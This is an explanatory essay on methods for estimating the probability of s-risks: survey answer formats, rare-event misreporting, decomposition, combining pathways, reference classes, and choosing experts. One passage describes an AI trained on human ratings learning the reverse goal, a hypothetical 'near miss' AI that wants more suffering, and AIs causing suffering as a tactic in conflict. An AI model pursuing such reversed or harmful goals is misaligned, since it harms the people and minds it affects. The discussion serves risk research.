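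One way to avoid this is to ask separately how likely the total is to exceed each threshold. The answers must not rise as the thresholds go up, but forecasters don't have to divide 100 points among them. For extinction, a commenter on the institute's post similarly suggested adding questions between the tournament's two thresholds, which were the death of 10% of humanity and a fall to 5,000 survivors (a loss of 99.99994%). The commenter suspected that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% or 99.99% instead of the higher threshold.

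Some evidence favours asking for more than one number. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled what information people saw and so knew the correct answers. People were more accurate when they built an entire distribution on a graphical interface than when they answered direct questions about its features. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) asked 1,147 people for the amount that matched a fixed probability, rather than the probability of passing a fixed amount, and these answers were more reliable. The s-risk equivalent would be "What amount of suffering has a 1% chance of being exceeded?" However, neither study was about extreme events, and a respondent who can't tell 1% from 0.01% would struggle with this version too.

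### Why people misreport small probabilities

People report the probabilities of ordinary events fairly well. In a large US survey of health and retirement, people's average stated chance of survival is very close to the figure in life tables (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018). People have more trouble reporting very small probabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, they usually treat an unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it.

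Rounding is the simplest source of error. A respondent with a credence of 1 in 10,000 who answers in whole percentages must choose between 0%, which means the event is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament data, found that even among superforecasters, between five and eight answered zero, depending on the type of extinction. Some may have meant "impossible" and others "too small to bother with", but the data don't show which.

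Other respondents answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. If 10 people out of 100 do this and the other 90 answer 0.01%, the group's mean is about 5%, almost entirely because of the 10 who don't know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that fewer people answered exactly 50% when they marked a visual scale, with or without a magnifier for the part around the mark, than when they typed in a percentage. The instructions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* explained that 50% means an event is as likely as not. Surveys can also offer a "don't know" option, as Saeri and colleagues did for their questions about vulnerability and responsibility.

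Trying to be humble can also push answers up. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a giant eruption at the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% confident that there won't be one, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. An expert who is unsure about digital minds could easily make the same mistake with s-risks, but nobody has a scientific estimate to compare the answer with.

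Percentages may make this worse. In everyday life they nearly always lie between 1% and 100%, and people use odds for rarer events, such as winning a lottery. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, for example, Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. Asked whether she meant zero, she said "maybe like 15%".

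Replacing numbers with words would not help. A US Holocaust Memorial Museum summary of forecasting research describes a comparison in which forecasters' exact probabilities were significantly more accurate than the same forecasts rounded into broad verbal categories. In the US intelligence community's vocabulary, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, which is far above many people's estimates for s-risks.

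### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most dramatic evidence on answer formats comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. The institute first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, as a percentage. The median answer was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. These answers looked reasonable because they fell between those of superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and experts (6% and 3%).

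The institute then surveyed respondents from the same sample again, showing them a list of about ten events and their probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents answered by completing the phrase "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with the list | Ratio |
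|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The new medians were almost six orders of magnitude lower. As titotal points out, at least one set of answers must be wrong by a huge factor, and both might be.

The experiment can't show whether the odds or the list caused the drop, because both changed at once. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* thought that odds alone would have a large effect. Another suspected the list, and proposed showing some people rare events expressed as percentages and others common events expressed as odds. The first group should give very low answers if the list is responsible, and the second group should if the odds are.

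A later survey partly supports the second commenter's suspicion. The institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the new lowest number. Karger says they may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to convey that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 10 million" means only "very low", and nobody should use it in an expected value calculation.

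Experts on s-risks might not shift by the same amount. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would change the estimates greatly. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group. Experts on s-risks may shift more than experts on extinction, because so few of them have ever estimated the probability of the event.

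Until someone runs that test, it is sensible to assign respondents to the two formats at random and publish both sets of answers. If the medians differ by a factor of a hundred, readers will know that the format alone can change the estimate that much. They couldn't detect this effect from a survey that used only one format.

### Logarithmic scales, comparisons and risk ladders

On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, every probability below 1% falls in the first hundredth of the line. A logarithmic scale gives the same space to each factor of ten, so the distance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 is the same as from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. This suits the range of opinion, since AI experts in the tournament gave probabilities from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 for extinction caused by AI within a few years.

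A commenter on the institute's 2023 post suggested a two-step version, in which respondents first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This requires no knowledge of lightning deaths, but nobody seems to have tested it on catastrophic risks. Respondents with no idea may also choose the middle of a logarithmic scale, just as they may choose 50% on a percentage scale. The middle is 1 in 100 if the scale ends at 1 in 10,000, and 1 in 100,000 if it ends at 1 in 10 billion. A logarithmic scale also has no zero, so it needs a separate box for "impossible".

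In a paired comparison, the respondent only has to say which of two events is more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris describe this as a method borrowed from psychophysics, the study of how people perceive quantities such as brightness. The asker can use the answers to narrow the range in which the respondent's estimate lies. If the range runs from 1 in 10 billion to 1, a comparison with an event whose probability is 1 in 100,000 halves it on a logarithmic scale. Four comparisons that each halve the remaining range reduce it from ten orders of magnitude to about 0.6, a factor of roughly four.

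During the interview, Karger demonstrated a comparison with a known risk on Rodriguez. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger then said that the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez decided that deaths from stings were probably more common and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. One successful guess is very weak evidence, and Karger said that nobody knew whether the method would help on average. In early results from a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of rare events than others, but Karger did not yet want to say which worked well.

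A risk ladder lists many familiar events in order of probability, and the respondent decides where the new one belongs. The list in the "1 in X" experiment was in effect a risk ladder, and the best available warning about the method is what happened when the institute removed the lowest entries. A ladder's lowest entry should be far below any probability that respondents are likely to have in mind. The ladder should also have plenty of entries in the middle, so that a person who thinks an s-risk is fairly likely doesn't feel that their answer is unusual.

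Comparisons with lightning have a further weakness for s-risks. The death rate from lightning is known, and respondents who struggle to estimate it mostly just don't know the figure. S-risks have no known rate, so a ladder can help respondents understand what 1 in 300,000 means, but it can't help them judge whether an s-risk is that likely.

### A worked question

A poor version of an s-risk question is short:

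> How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that an s-risk will occur?

To fix this, the asker needs a unit of suffering. Let one farm-year be the total suffering of all animals in factory farms during 2025. Animals have lived on Earth for roughly 600 million years. If an average year contained 1,000 farm-years of suffering, the total so far would be about 600 billion farm-years. The top level of the scale could reasonably start at 10 trillion farm-years, about 17 times that total. The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary, but it affects only how people interpret the answers, and respondents never need to see it.

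> Consider all the suffering between 2027 and the end of 2200 that results from the actions of people, or of systems that people built. Include people, animals and digital minds. Do not subtract happiness. Forecast what will happen, allowing for any efforts to prevent it.
>
> 1. How likely is it that digital minds can suffer?
> 2. Assume that they can. How likely is it that the total exceeds (a) 10,000 farm-years, (b) 10 million, (c) 10 billion, (d) 10 trillion?
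> 3. Now assume that they cannot, and answer (a) to (d) again.
>
> You may also answer "impossible", "less than 1 in a billion" or "don't know".

If factory farming continued at its 2025 level, it would add 174 farm-years over the period, well below the lowest threshold. The question does not cover natural s-risks, which would need a separate question.

Half the respondents, chosen at random, would answer in percentages with as many decimal places as they like, and the other half as "1 in X". Both halves would see the same list of familiar events, with probabilities in their own format, and could revise an answer after seeing it converted into the other format. The instructions could describe a few ways an s-risk might happen, but should not give a probability for each, because people may judge an outcome less likely after seeing the probability of every path to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood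 Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) traced much of this effect to a small group who gave extremely low answers.

Respondents may still find it hard to compare a digital mind's suffering with a hen's. Saeri and colleagues had six experts think aloud while using a draft of their severity scale and changed its thresholds as a result. A similar trial would show whether respondents can use farm-years at all.

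Suppose one respondent gives 80% to question 1, and answers the rest like this:

| Total exceeds | If digital minds can suffer | If they cannot | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 farm-years | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 | About 1 in 6 |
| 10 million | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 25 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 250 |
| 10 trillion | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 2,500 |

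The last column comes from the formula for P(S). For the top level it is 0.8 × 1/2,000 + 0.2 × 1/10,000,000, or about 0.04%. A reader who thinks that an average year of animal life contained only one farm-year of suffering would put the total so far at 600 million, and could use the 10 billion row instead. From the same answers, that reader would get 1 in 250, or 0.4%, which is ten times the figure for the top level.

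## Building an estimate from causes, precedents and arguments

Someone answering a well-written question about s-risks still has to turn arguments into a number. The methods for doing this come mostly from research on extinction and industrial accidents. They also work for s-risks, but nobody has reliable inputs, so any worked example has to use invented ones.

### Reasons to expect more than a negligible probability

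In *Non-Negligible*, the Center for Reducing Suffering gives four reasons for not treating s-risks as too unlikely to matter. An s-risk could come about in many ways. The mechanisms are already familiar from tyranny, factory farming and life in the wild. Technology keeps making new things possible, including kinds of harm that earlier generations couldn't imagine. And the future population could be so large that a disaster affecting a tiny fraction of it would still be astronomical in scale.

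DiGiovanni adds more precedents. Slaveholders caused enormous suffering mostly because they gave no moral weight to the people whose labour they wanted. Scientists have experimented on animals and on people who didn't consent, and a future civilization might do something similar to minds in detailed simulations. As for deliberate harm, few people want others to suffer indiscriminately, but many think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires. Sadism also tends to occur with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, so people who enjoy cruelty may be unusually good at manipulating their way into power.

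These precedents show that the mechanisms exist, but none of them was large enough to be an s-risk. Technology and population growth would have to increase the scale of the harm, but technology can also reduce suffering. Cultivated meat, for instance, might eliminate the demand for factory farming.

### Reasons to expect a very low probability

DiGiovanni mentions two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. The second reason is more serious. The lack of direct evidence is a weak reason, since no past century had the technology that most s-risks require.

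The fullest version of this argument is in Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They compare what future agents will want with what we would want after long reflection. Future agents might share our values, care about things to which we are indifferent, or value exactly what we consider bad. There are so many possible preferences that an exact reversal of ours seems very unlikely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that most people today would prefer others to be happy, all else equal, and that people cause suffering mainly because they are indifferent or lazy. If future agents deliberately create minds with extreme experiences, we should therefore expect them to create far more blissful minds than tormented ones.

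This is a good argument against agential s-risks, but a much weaker one against incidental s-risks. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that agents who are indifferent to suffering could cause a great deal of it as a side effect, and that some of the most discussed s-risks are incidental. They expect that even a little concern for digital workers would greatly reduce this suffering, partly because designers could give such minds good lives. But that requires someone with power to care about them.

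Their conclusion is also about the overall value of the future, including its happiness, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still consider an s-risk likely.

Even for agential s-risks, picking at random from all possible preferences may be the wrong model. DiGiovanni describes a "near miss", in which developers try to make an AI care about suffering and a small error makes it want more suffering instead. In a harmless bug of this type, OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but it learned to produce as many of them as possible. AIs in conflict might also cause suffering as a tactic, even if none of them wanted it for its own sake.

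### Bad outcomes that few people expected

In 1900, Germany was a colonial power where antisemitism was widespread. Even so, Vinding suspects that the average German at the time would have given a very low probability to the atrocities the country committed four decades later. In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding uses this and other historical cases to argue against confident optimism about the future.

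In the other cases, moral arguments failed to prevent harm. The Buddhist monk Shantideva wrote a compelling defence of compassion for all sentient beings around 700, and 1,300 years later most people still don't live by it. Lewis Gompertz and J. Howard Moore argued against exploiting animals before factory farming existed, and Moore predicted in 1906 that such views would one day "represent Public Opinion and Law". Neither seems to have foreseen that animals would be treated much worse, and in far greater numbers.

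These cases weaken the argument that moral progress will prevent s-risks, but they don't show how often optimism fails, because Vinding selected cases that turned out badly. To estimate a rate, someone would have to count how many of the major countries in 1900, for example, went on to commit atrocities on that scale, and how many predicted disasters never happened. We also have no record of what probability Germans would have given to such atrocities beforehand. A low estimate might have been reasonable on the evidence of the time, since events with a probability of 1% do sometimes happen.

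Estimators can learn from Vinding that failing to imagine how a society would reach a terrible outcome isn't enough to justify a probability as low as one in a million.

### Multiplying steps

Decomposition means breaking an event into steps that must all happen and multiplying their probabilities. Each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. An s-risk might need four steps. The middle column of this table has one set of invented probabilities for them, and the outer columns show the effect of cutting each probability by a third or raising it by half.

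| Step, given the ones above it | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large population exists | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Its members can suffer | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| Their conditions cause suffering on an astronomical scale | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| **All four** | **0.18%** | **0.9%** | **4.6%** |

Together, these changes move the result by a factor of about 26, even though each one looks small and most people couldn't say whether 20% or 30% better describes their view of a step.

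Another easy mistake is to forget that each step's probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Someone might give the last step 30% because societies often correct their worst abuses. But a society that has already allowed astronomical suffering to begin is probably either indifferent to it or unable to control those responsible. If the estimator raises the last step to 70% for that reason, the middle estimate goes from 0.9% to 2.1%.

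Experts on other risks have the same difficulty. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses would start a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker catches the virus and biosecurity then fails. The results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

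Adding steps makes almost any event look improbable. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, and twenty to about 1%. A long chain is legitimate if every step is necessary and the estimator is willing to assign 99% where that is right. In practice, people split one requirement into several overlapping ones and hesitate to go above 90% on any of them. A long chain also describes only one route to the outcome. If one step is "a company builds the minds", the product leaves out every future in which a government builds them.

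### Spread-out inputs

Some people express their uncertainty about each step as a range instead of one number. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, argues that this greatly changes the conclusions. The essay is about the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity, not about s-risks, but the mathematics applies to any chain of uncertain steps.

The essay uses a survey of 42 people who gave probabilities for six steps leading to such a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives 18.7%. A simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of all the results, which is an average on a logarithmic scale, was 1.6%.

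The results bunch towards the low end because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Six steps at 60% each multiply to about 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it only to 1.3%.

That part of the essay is correct, but an estimator shouldn't adopt the geometric mean as a credence. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30% should give the event a probability of about 15%, the ordinary average. If the inputs are independent, the average of their products equals the product of their averages, so spreading the inputs out around the same averages leaves the credence unchanged. The essay gives the simulation's simple average as perhaps 15%, not far from the original 18.7%, and acknowledges that readers could dispute which average makes for fair betting odds.

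In the s-risk example, suppose the estimator's 20% for terrible conditions reflects an even split between 2% and 38%. The full product is then either 0.09% or 1.71%. The geometric mean of these is 0.39%, but an expected value calculation should use the ordinary average, which is still 0.9%.

The spread is still useful because it shows which question to research. In the essay's survey, answers about whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity were among those that best separated safe futures from dangerous ones. In the s-risk example, settling the question about conditions would either nearly double the estimate or cut it by 90%.

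Correlation between inputs changes the average, and the essay warns that its method handles it badly. If each of four steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 50%, the average product is 0.81% when the steps vary independently and 3.1% when they are all high or all low together. S-risk inputs are probably correlated to some extent, because a civilization that doesn't care about digital minds is more likely both to give them terrible conditions and to leave them in those conditions.

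### Adding pathways

Decomposition gives the probability of one route to an s-risk. If there are several routes, an estimator needs the probability that at least one of them happens. For independent pathways this is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If five independent pathways each have a 1% probability, the probability that at least one happens is 4.9%. If instead either all five happen or none does, that probability is only 1%.

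The Center for Reducing Suffering describes the pathways as independent. Its example is that learning that digital minds are impossible would not directly address industrialized animal exploitation or authoritarian control. That is true, but it shows only that some pathways don't need digital minds. For the pathways to be independent, learning about any one of them must leave the probabilities of all the others unchanged.

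The pathways almost certainly fail that test, because they share conditions. Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, lists four that make s-risks in general more likely or more severe:

- advanced technology, especially the ability to settle space;
- a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, competition or indifference;
- weak security and law enforcement;
- polarisation between groups with very different values.

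Farms, digital workforces and dictatorships all lose much of their potential scale if nobody ever settles space. Indifference to nonhuman minds endangers both animals and digital minds. Baumann also guesses that a world with all four conditions is more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that otherwise functions well can partly compensate for a single problem. For example, a government that enforces fair compromises might protect digital minds even if few citizens care about them.

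How much this matters depends on how rare the shared condition is. In the next table, each of five pathways has an overall probability of 1%, but all five require the same condition, such as large-scale space settlement. Given that condition, the pathways are independent.

| Probability of the condition | Each pathway, given the condition | At least one pathway |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (fully independent) | 1% | 4.9% |
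| 20% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% |

A shared condition with a probability of 20% hardly changes the total. So although the claim of independence is wrong, the center's conclusion mostly holds. Several unlikely pathways still add up to something noticeably more likely, unless the shared condition is nearly as improbable as the pathways themselves.

Dependence between pathways has a bigger effect on long lists. A hundred independent pathways at 1% each would give a 63% chance that at least one occurs. If all of them require a condition with a probability of 20%, that chance can't exceed 20%, however long the list is.

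Some pathways may also become less likely as others become more likely. DiGiovanni points out that progress in making AI follow human intentions reduces the danger from uncontrolled AI, but could help malevolent people and make near misses more likely. If the five pathways were mutually exclusive, the total would be exactly 5%.

The inputs are a greater worry than the formula. Someone unwilling to assign any scenario a probability below 1% will get a combined probability of at least 4.9% from five scenarios, even if all five are practically impossible.

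Engineers combine multiplication and addition in a fault tree. They put the failure at the top and work backwards through its possible causes, using an "and" gate where several things must go wrong and an "or" gate where any one is enough. A Bayesian network is a more general version in which the probability of each event can depend on others, so an estimator can enter a condition like space settlement once and connect it to every pathway that depends on it. Beard and colleagues consider Bayesian networks very promising, but when they wrote, nobody had used one to study existential risk directly.

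### Starting from a reference class

An estimator can also start with how often similar things have happened. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that stories are a bad way to predict the future because most are too specific to be probable. An estimate based on a reference class of past cases doesn't depend on a particular story, though the estimator has to decide which cases count as similar.

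The closest model for s-risks is a collection of reference classes for catastrophes caused by superhuman AI, which Freitas-Groff assembled in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. Five of the classes give these weighted averages:

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 6.69% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.94% |
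| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The estimated probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Freitas-Groff intends this as a starting point for further adjustment.

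Each reference class has an obvious weakness. Humans drove many large animals extinct, but AI may not affect people in the same way. Asteroids and supernovas don't pursue goals, as an AI might. Critics call arguing over these classes "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate relies on.

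The figure for inventions also illustrates how to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which turns k events in n cases into a probability of (k + 0.5) / (n + 1). With no extinctions in 81 inventions, this gives 0.61%. Another common prior, which gives (k + 1) / (n + 2), would roughly double the estimate to 1.2% from the same record.

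A reference class for s-risks could be new ways of using people or animals for production, two of which, plantation slavery and factory farming, caused suffering on a vast scale. If there have been 20 such developments, the first formula gives 2.5 / 21, or 12%. If a historian counts 200 instead, it gives 1.2%. Another possible class is regimes that gained unchallenged power, counting those that used it for mass cruelty. A third is AI training runs, counting those in which the system learned the opposite of what its developers intended.

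These classes are about the mechanism, and none of their members reached the scale of an s-risk. An estimator would still have to judge how likely the next case is to be thousands of times larger, and extrapolation that far is very unreliable. titotal extended the statistical pattern in deaths from terrorist attacks to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. He advised readers not to take the number very seriously, partly because it lies so far beyond the data. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* shows the same problem in extrapolating from wars. Conflicts that kill more than about 0.1% of the world's population in a year are much rarer than the pattern among smaller ones would suggest. A curve based only on the largest conflicts therefore gives an astronomically low probability of extinction.

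History is in one respect a better guide to s-risks than to extinction. Any event that wiped out humanity would have left nobody to record it, so the historical record makes extinction look less likely than it was. Most s-risks would leave observers, so estimates of them are less subject to this bias.

Near misses can add to a short historical record. An event with a 0.4% chance of happening each year has about a 67% chance of not happening in a given century, but close calls during that century would still be evidence of how likely it is. OpenAI's reversed training run might count as a very small near miss.

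### Allowing for a faulty argument

Whatever the method, the estimator may have made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

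Suppose an argument implies that the probability of an s-risk is one in a billion. The estimator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, and would put the probability at 1% if it is. Multiplying those two figures and adding the roughly one in a billion from the case where the argument is right gives an overall estimate of about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility of error, and it is 10,000 times the figure from the argument alone.

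A 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains an error is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in top journals. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, though many were only rounding or transcription mistakes.

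An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the energy from one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old using a theory that left out heat from radioactive decay, which he didn't know about. In an s-risk estimate, the theory of consciousness might be wrong, the model might leave out a group with the power to cause harm, or someone might multiply two numbers incorrectly.

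Ord and colleagues developed the formula with particle colliders in mind. One analysis put the chance that a collider in New York would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw in its safety case. When they corrected the flaw, the estimated risk was still extremely low.

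*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^-40 for a later collider. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in that case, the overall probability would be about 10^-10, and the 10^-40 would make almost no difference to it.

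When an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, allowing for the chance that it is wrong will usually raise the estimate, because nearly every alternative is higher. A moderate estimate could move either way. The formula lowers very high estimates for the same reason. If an argument gives an s-risk a probability of 90% but has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the estimator would assign 1% if it were wrong, the result is about 63%.

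The hardest input to estimate is the probability of the event if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it should be for colliders. For an s-risk, a reasonable choice is the estimate one would have made without the argument, perhaps from decomposition or a reference class. Suppose a philosopher offers a proof that digital minds can't suffer, and an estimator concludes that an s-risk has a probability of one in a billion if the proof is sound. If the estimator is 90% convinced by the proof and would otherwise have said 1%, they should answer about 1 in 1,000.

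Separate arguments that a harm won't happen can together justify a lower probability estimate. The safety case for the later collider was that any black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would not easily lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. To defend a tiny probability, an s-risk estimator likewise needs several arguments that don't all rest on the same assumption about consciousness or human nature.

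### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues reviewed the methods that researchers have used to estimate the probability of human extinction and the collapse of civilization. About 45% of their sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on AI. They rated ten methods informally on four criteria. The ratings most relevant to s-risks are:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
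|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| One person's judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Structured group elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

No method was best overall. Adapting a large scientific model, such as a climate model, scored high on every criterion except ease of use, but there is no established model of astronomical suffering to adapt.

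Beard and colleagues also describe ways for one person to judge a risk more systematically. The person can divide the risk into threats that don't overlap, record how far each piece of evidence moves their belief, or imagine many possible futures and estimate what proportion end in catastrophe. These exercises require little more than writing down one's reasoning, but Beard and colleagues found no good example of any of them in their review of research on existential risk.

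Seth Baum replied in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that the ratings show a trade-off, since the methods that give better results are harder to use. He also argued that nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe separately from its severity, because a catastrophe is defined by passing some threshold of harm. This applies even more strongly to s-risks, where the threshold is so high. He questioned whether a number is always necessary, since an action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the probability, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

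In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted that there is a trade-off but maintained that researchers could easily improve on both counts. Their original review had suggested that many don't because they worry that admitting uncertainty will make them seem less credible, and because showing their reasoning makes it easier for others to find mistakes.

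## Choosing whom to ask and combining their answers

Beard and colleagues rated structured group elicitation above one person's judgment, but a group's estimate depends on who is in the group and how their answers are combined. When opinions differ by orders of magnitude, either choice can change the result by a factor of a hundred. Nearly all the evidence about these choices comes from forecasts of extinction and other catastrophes.

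### Who counts as an expert

Nobody can become an expert on s-risks the way a heart surgeon becomes an expert on surgery, by handling many cases and seeing the results. An organiser therefore has to invite people who know part of the subject or who are good at estimating probabilities in general.

Specialists in s-risks know the scenarios and arguments best, but there are very few of them, and most have probably read one another's work. Twenty specialists may therefore give the organiser far fewer than twenty independent judgments.

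AI researchers understand the technology behind many of the scenarios. Lukas Gloor, who co-wrote the working definition of an s-risk, has argued that people who study how to make AI follow human intentions may be better placed than s-risk specialists to prevent s-risks from AI, because so much depends on how future systems are designed and trained. But an expert in training AI systems may never have considered whether those systems could suffer.

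In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger says that superforecasters stay accurate over time on short-run questions, such as who will win a foreign election or the future price of gold. He adds that there is very little research on whether anyone forecasts improbable events well, because such events rarely happen.

Members of the public have no special knowledge, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction shifted by almost six orders of magnitude when they were given a different answer format and a list of rare events. Their attitudes may be more useful than their probability estimates. For instance, voters' willingness to pay to protect digital minds directly affects how likely an incidental s-risk is.

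An organiser can also divide the question and ask each group about the part it knows most about. Philosophers could judge whether digital minds can suffer, AI researchers could estimate how many there might be, and historians could estimate how often unchallenged regimes turn to mass cruelty. As in any decomposition, each answer would have to be conditional on the earlier steps.

### Who studies s-risks and who answers surveys

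Gloor says that he and others came to the subject by starting with a class of outcomes that would be overwhelmingly bad by their values, then looking for the most likely and most severe ways such outcomes could happen. He warns that working in this order invites confirmation bias and the winner's curse.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence for what one is looking for. Someone who spends years collecting ways an s-risk could happen will know more of those than reasons it wouldn't happen. The winner's curse is the overestimate that tends to result from picking the highest of several uncertain estimates. Suppose twenty scenarios each have a true probability of 0.1%, and a researcher's estimates are ten times too high for half of them and ten times too low for the rest. The scenario the researcher ranks as most likely will have an estimate of 1%, ten times its true probability.

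People who find s-risks far-fetched seldom study them and have little reason to answer a survey about them. Caviola and Saad suspected a similar selection bias among their respondents. When the Forecasting Research Institute was recruiting for its tournament on existential risk, three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't think the risks were serious and didn't expect to enjoy forecasting them. But Karger suggests that some of the most worried experts may have stayed away because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks.

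A survey's result can depend heavily on who answers it. Suppose that, of 100 people who have thought about s-risks, 20 would give a probability of 5% and 80 would give 0.01%. If 15 of the 20 answer the survey but only eight of the 80 do, most of the responses will be 5%, even though only a fifth of the whole group holds that view.

| | All 100 people | The 23 who answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% | 3.3% |
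| Median | 0.01% | 5% |

The median is wrong by a factor of 500 here, despite its reputation for resisting extreme answers, because the worried people went from a minority to a majority. No method of averaging can recover the answers of people who didn't take part.

The best protection against an unrepresentative sample is to start from a defined list of people. Karger contrasts the tournament with surveys of AI researchers that invite people who have published computer science papers, which lets readers know what population the respondents came from. An s-risk survey could invite everyone who has published on digital minds or global catastrophes in a chosen set of journals, pay them for their time, and ask those who decline one quick question.

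### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general.

To find experts, the institute contacted research labs, university departments and organisations working on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose among them based on their publications and work history. About 42% of the chosen experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a "convenience sample" and doesn't claim that they represent experts in general.

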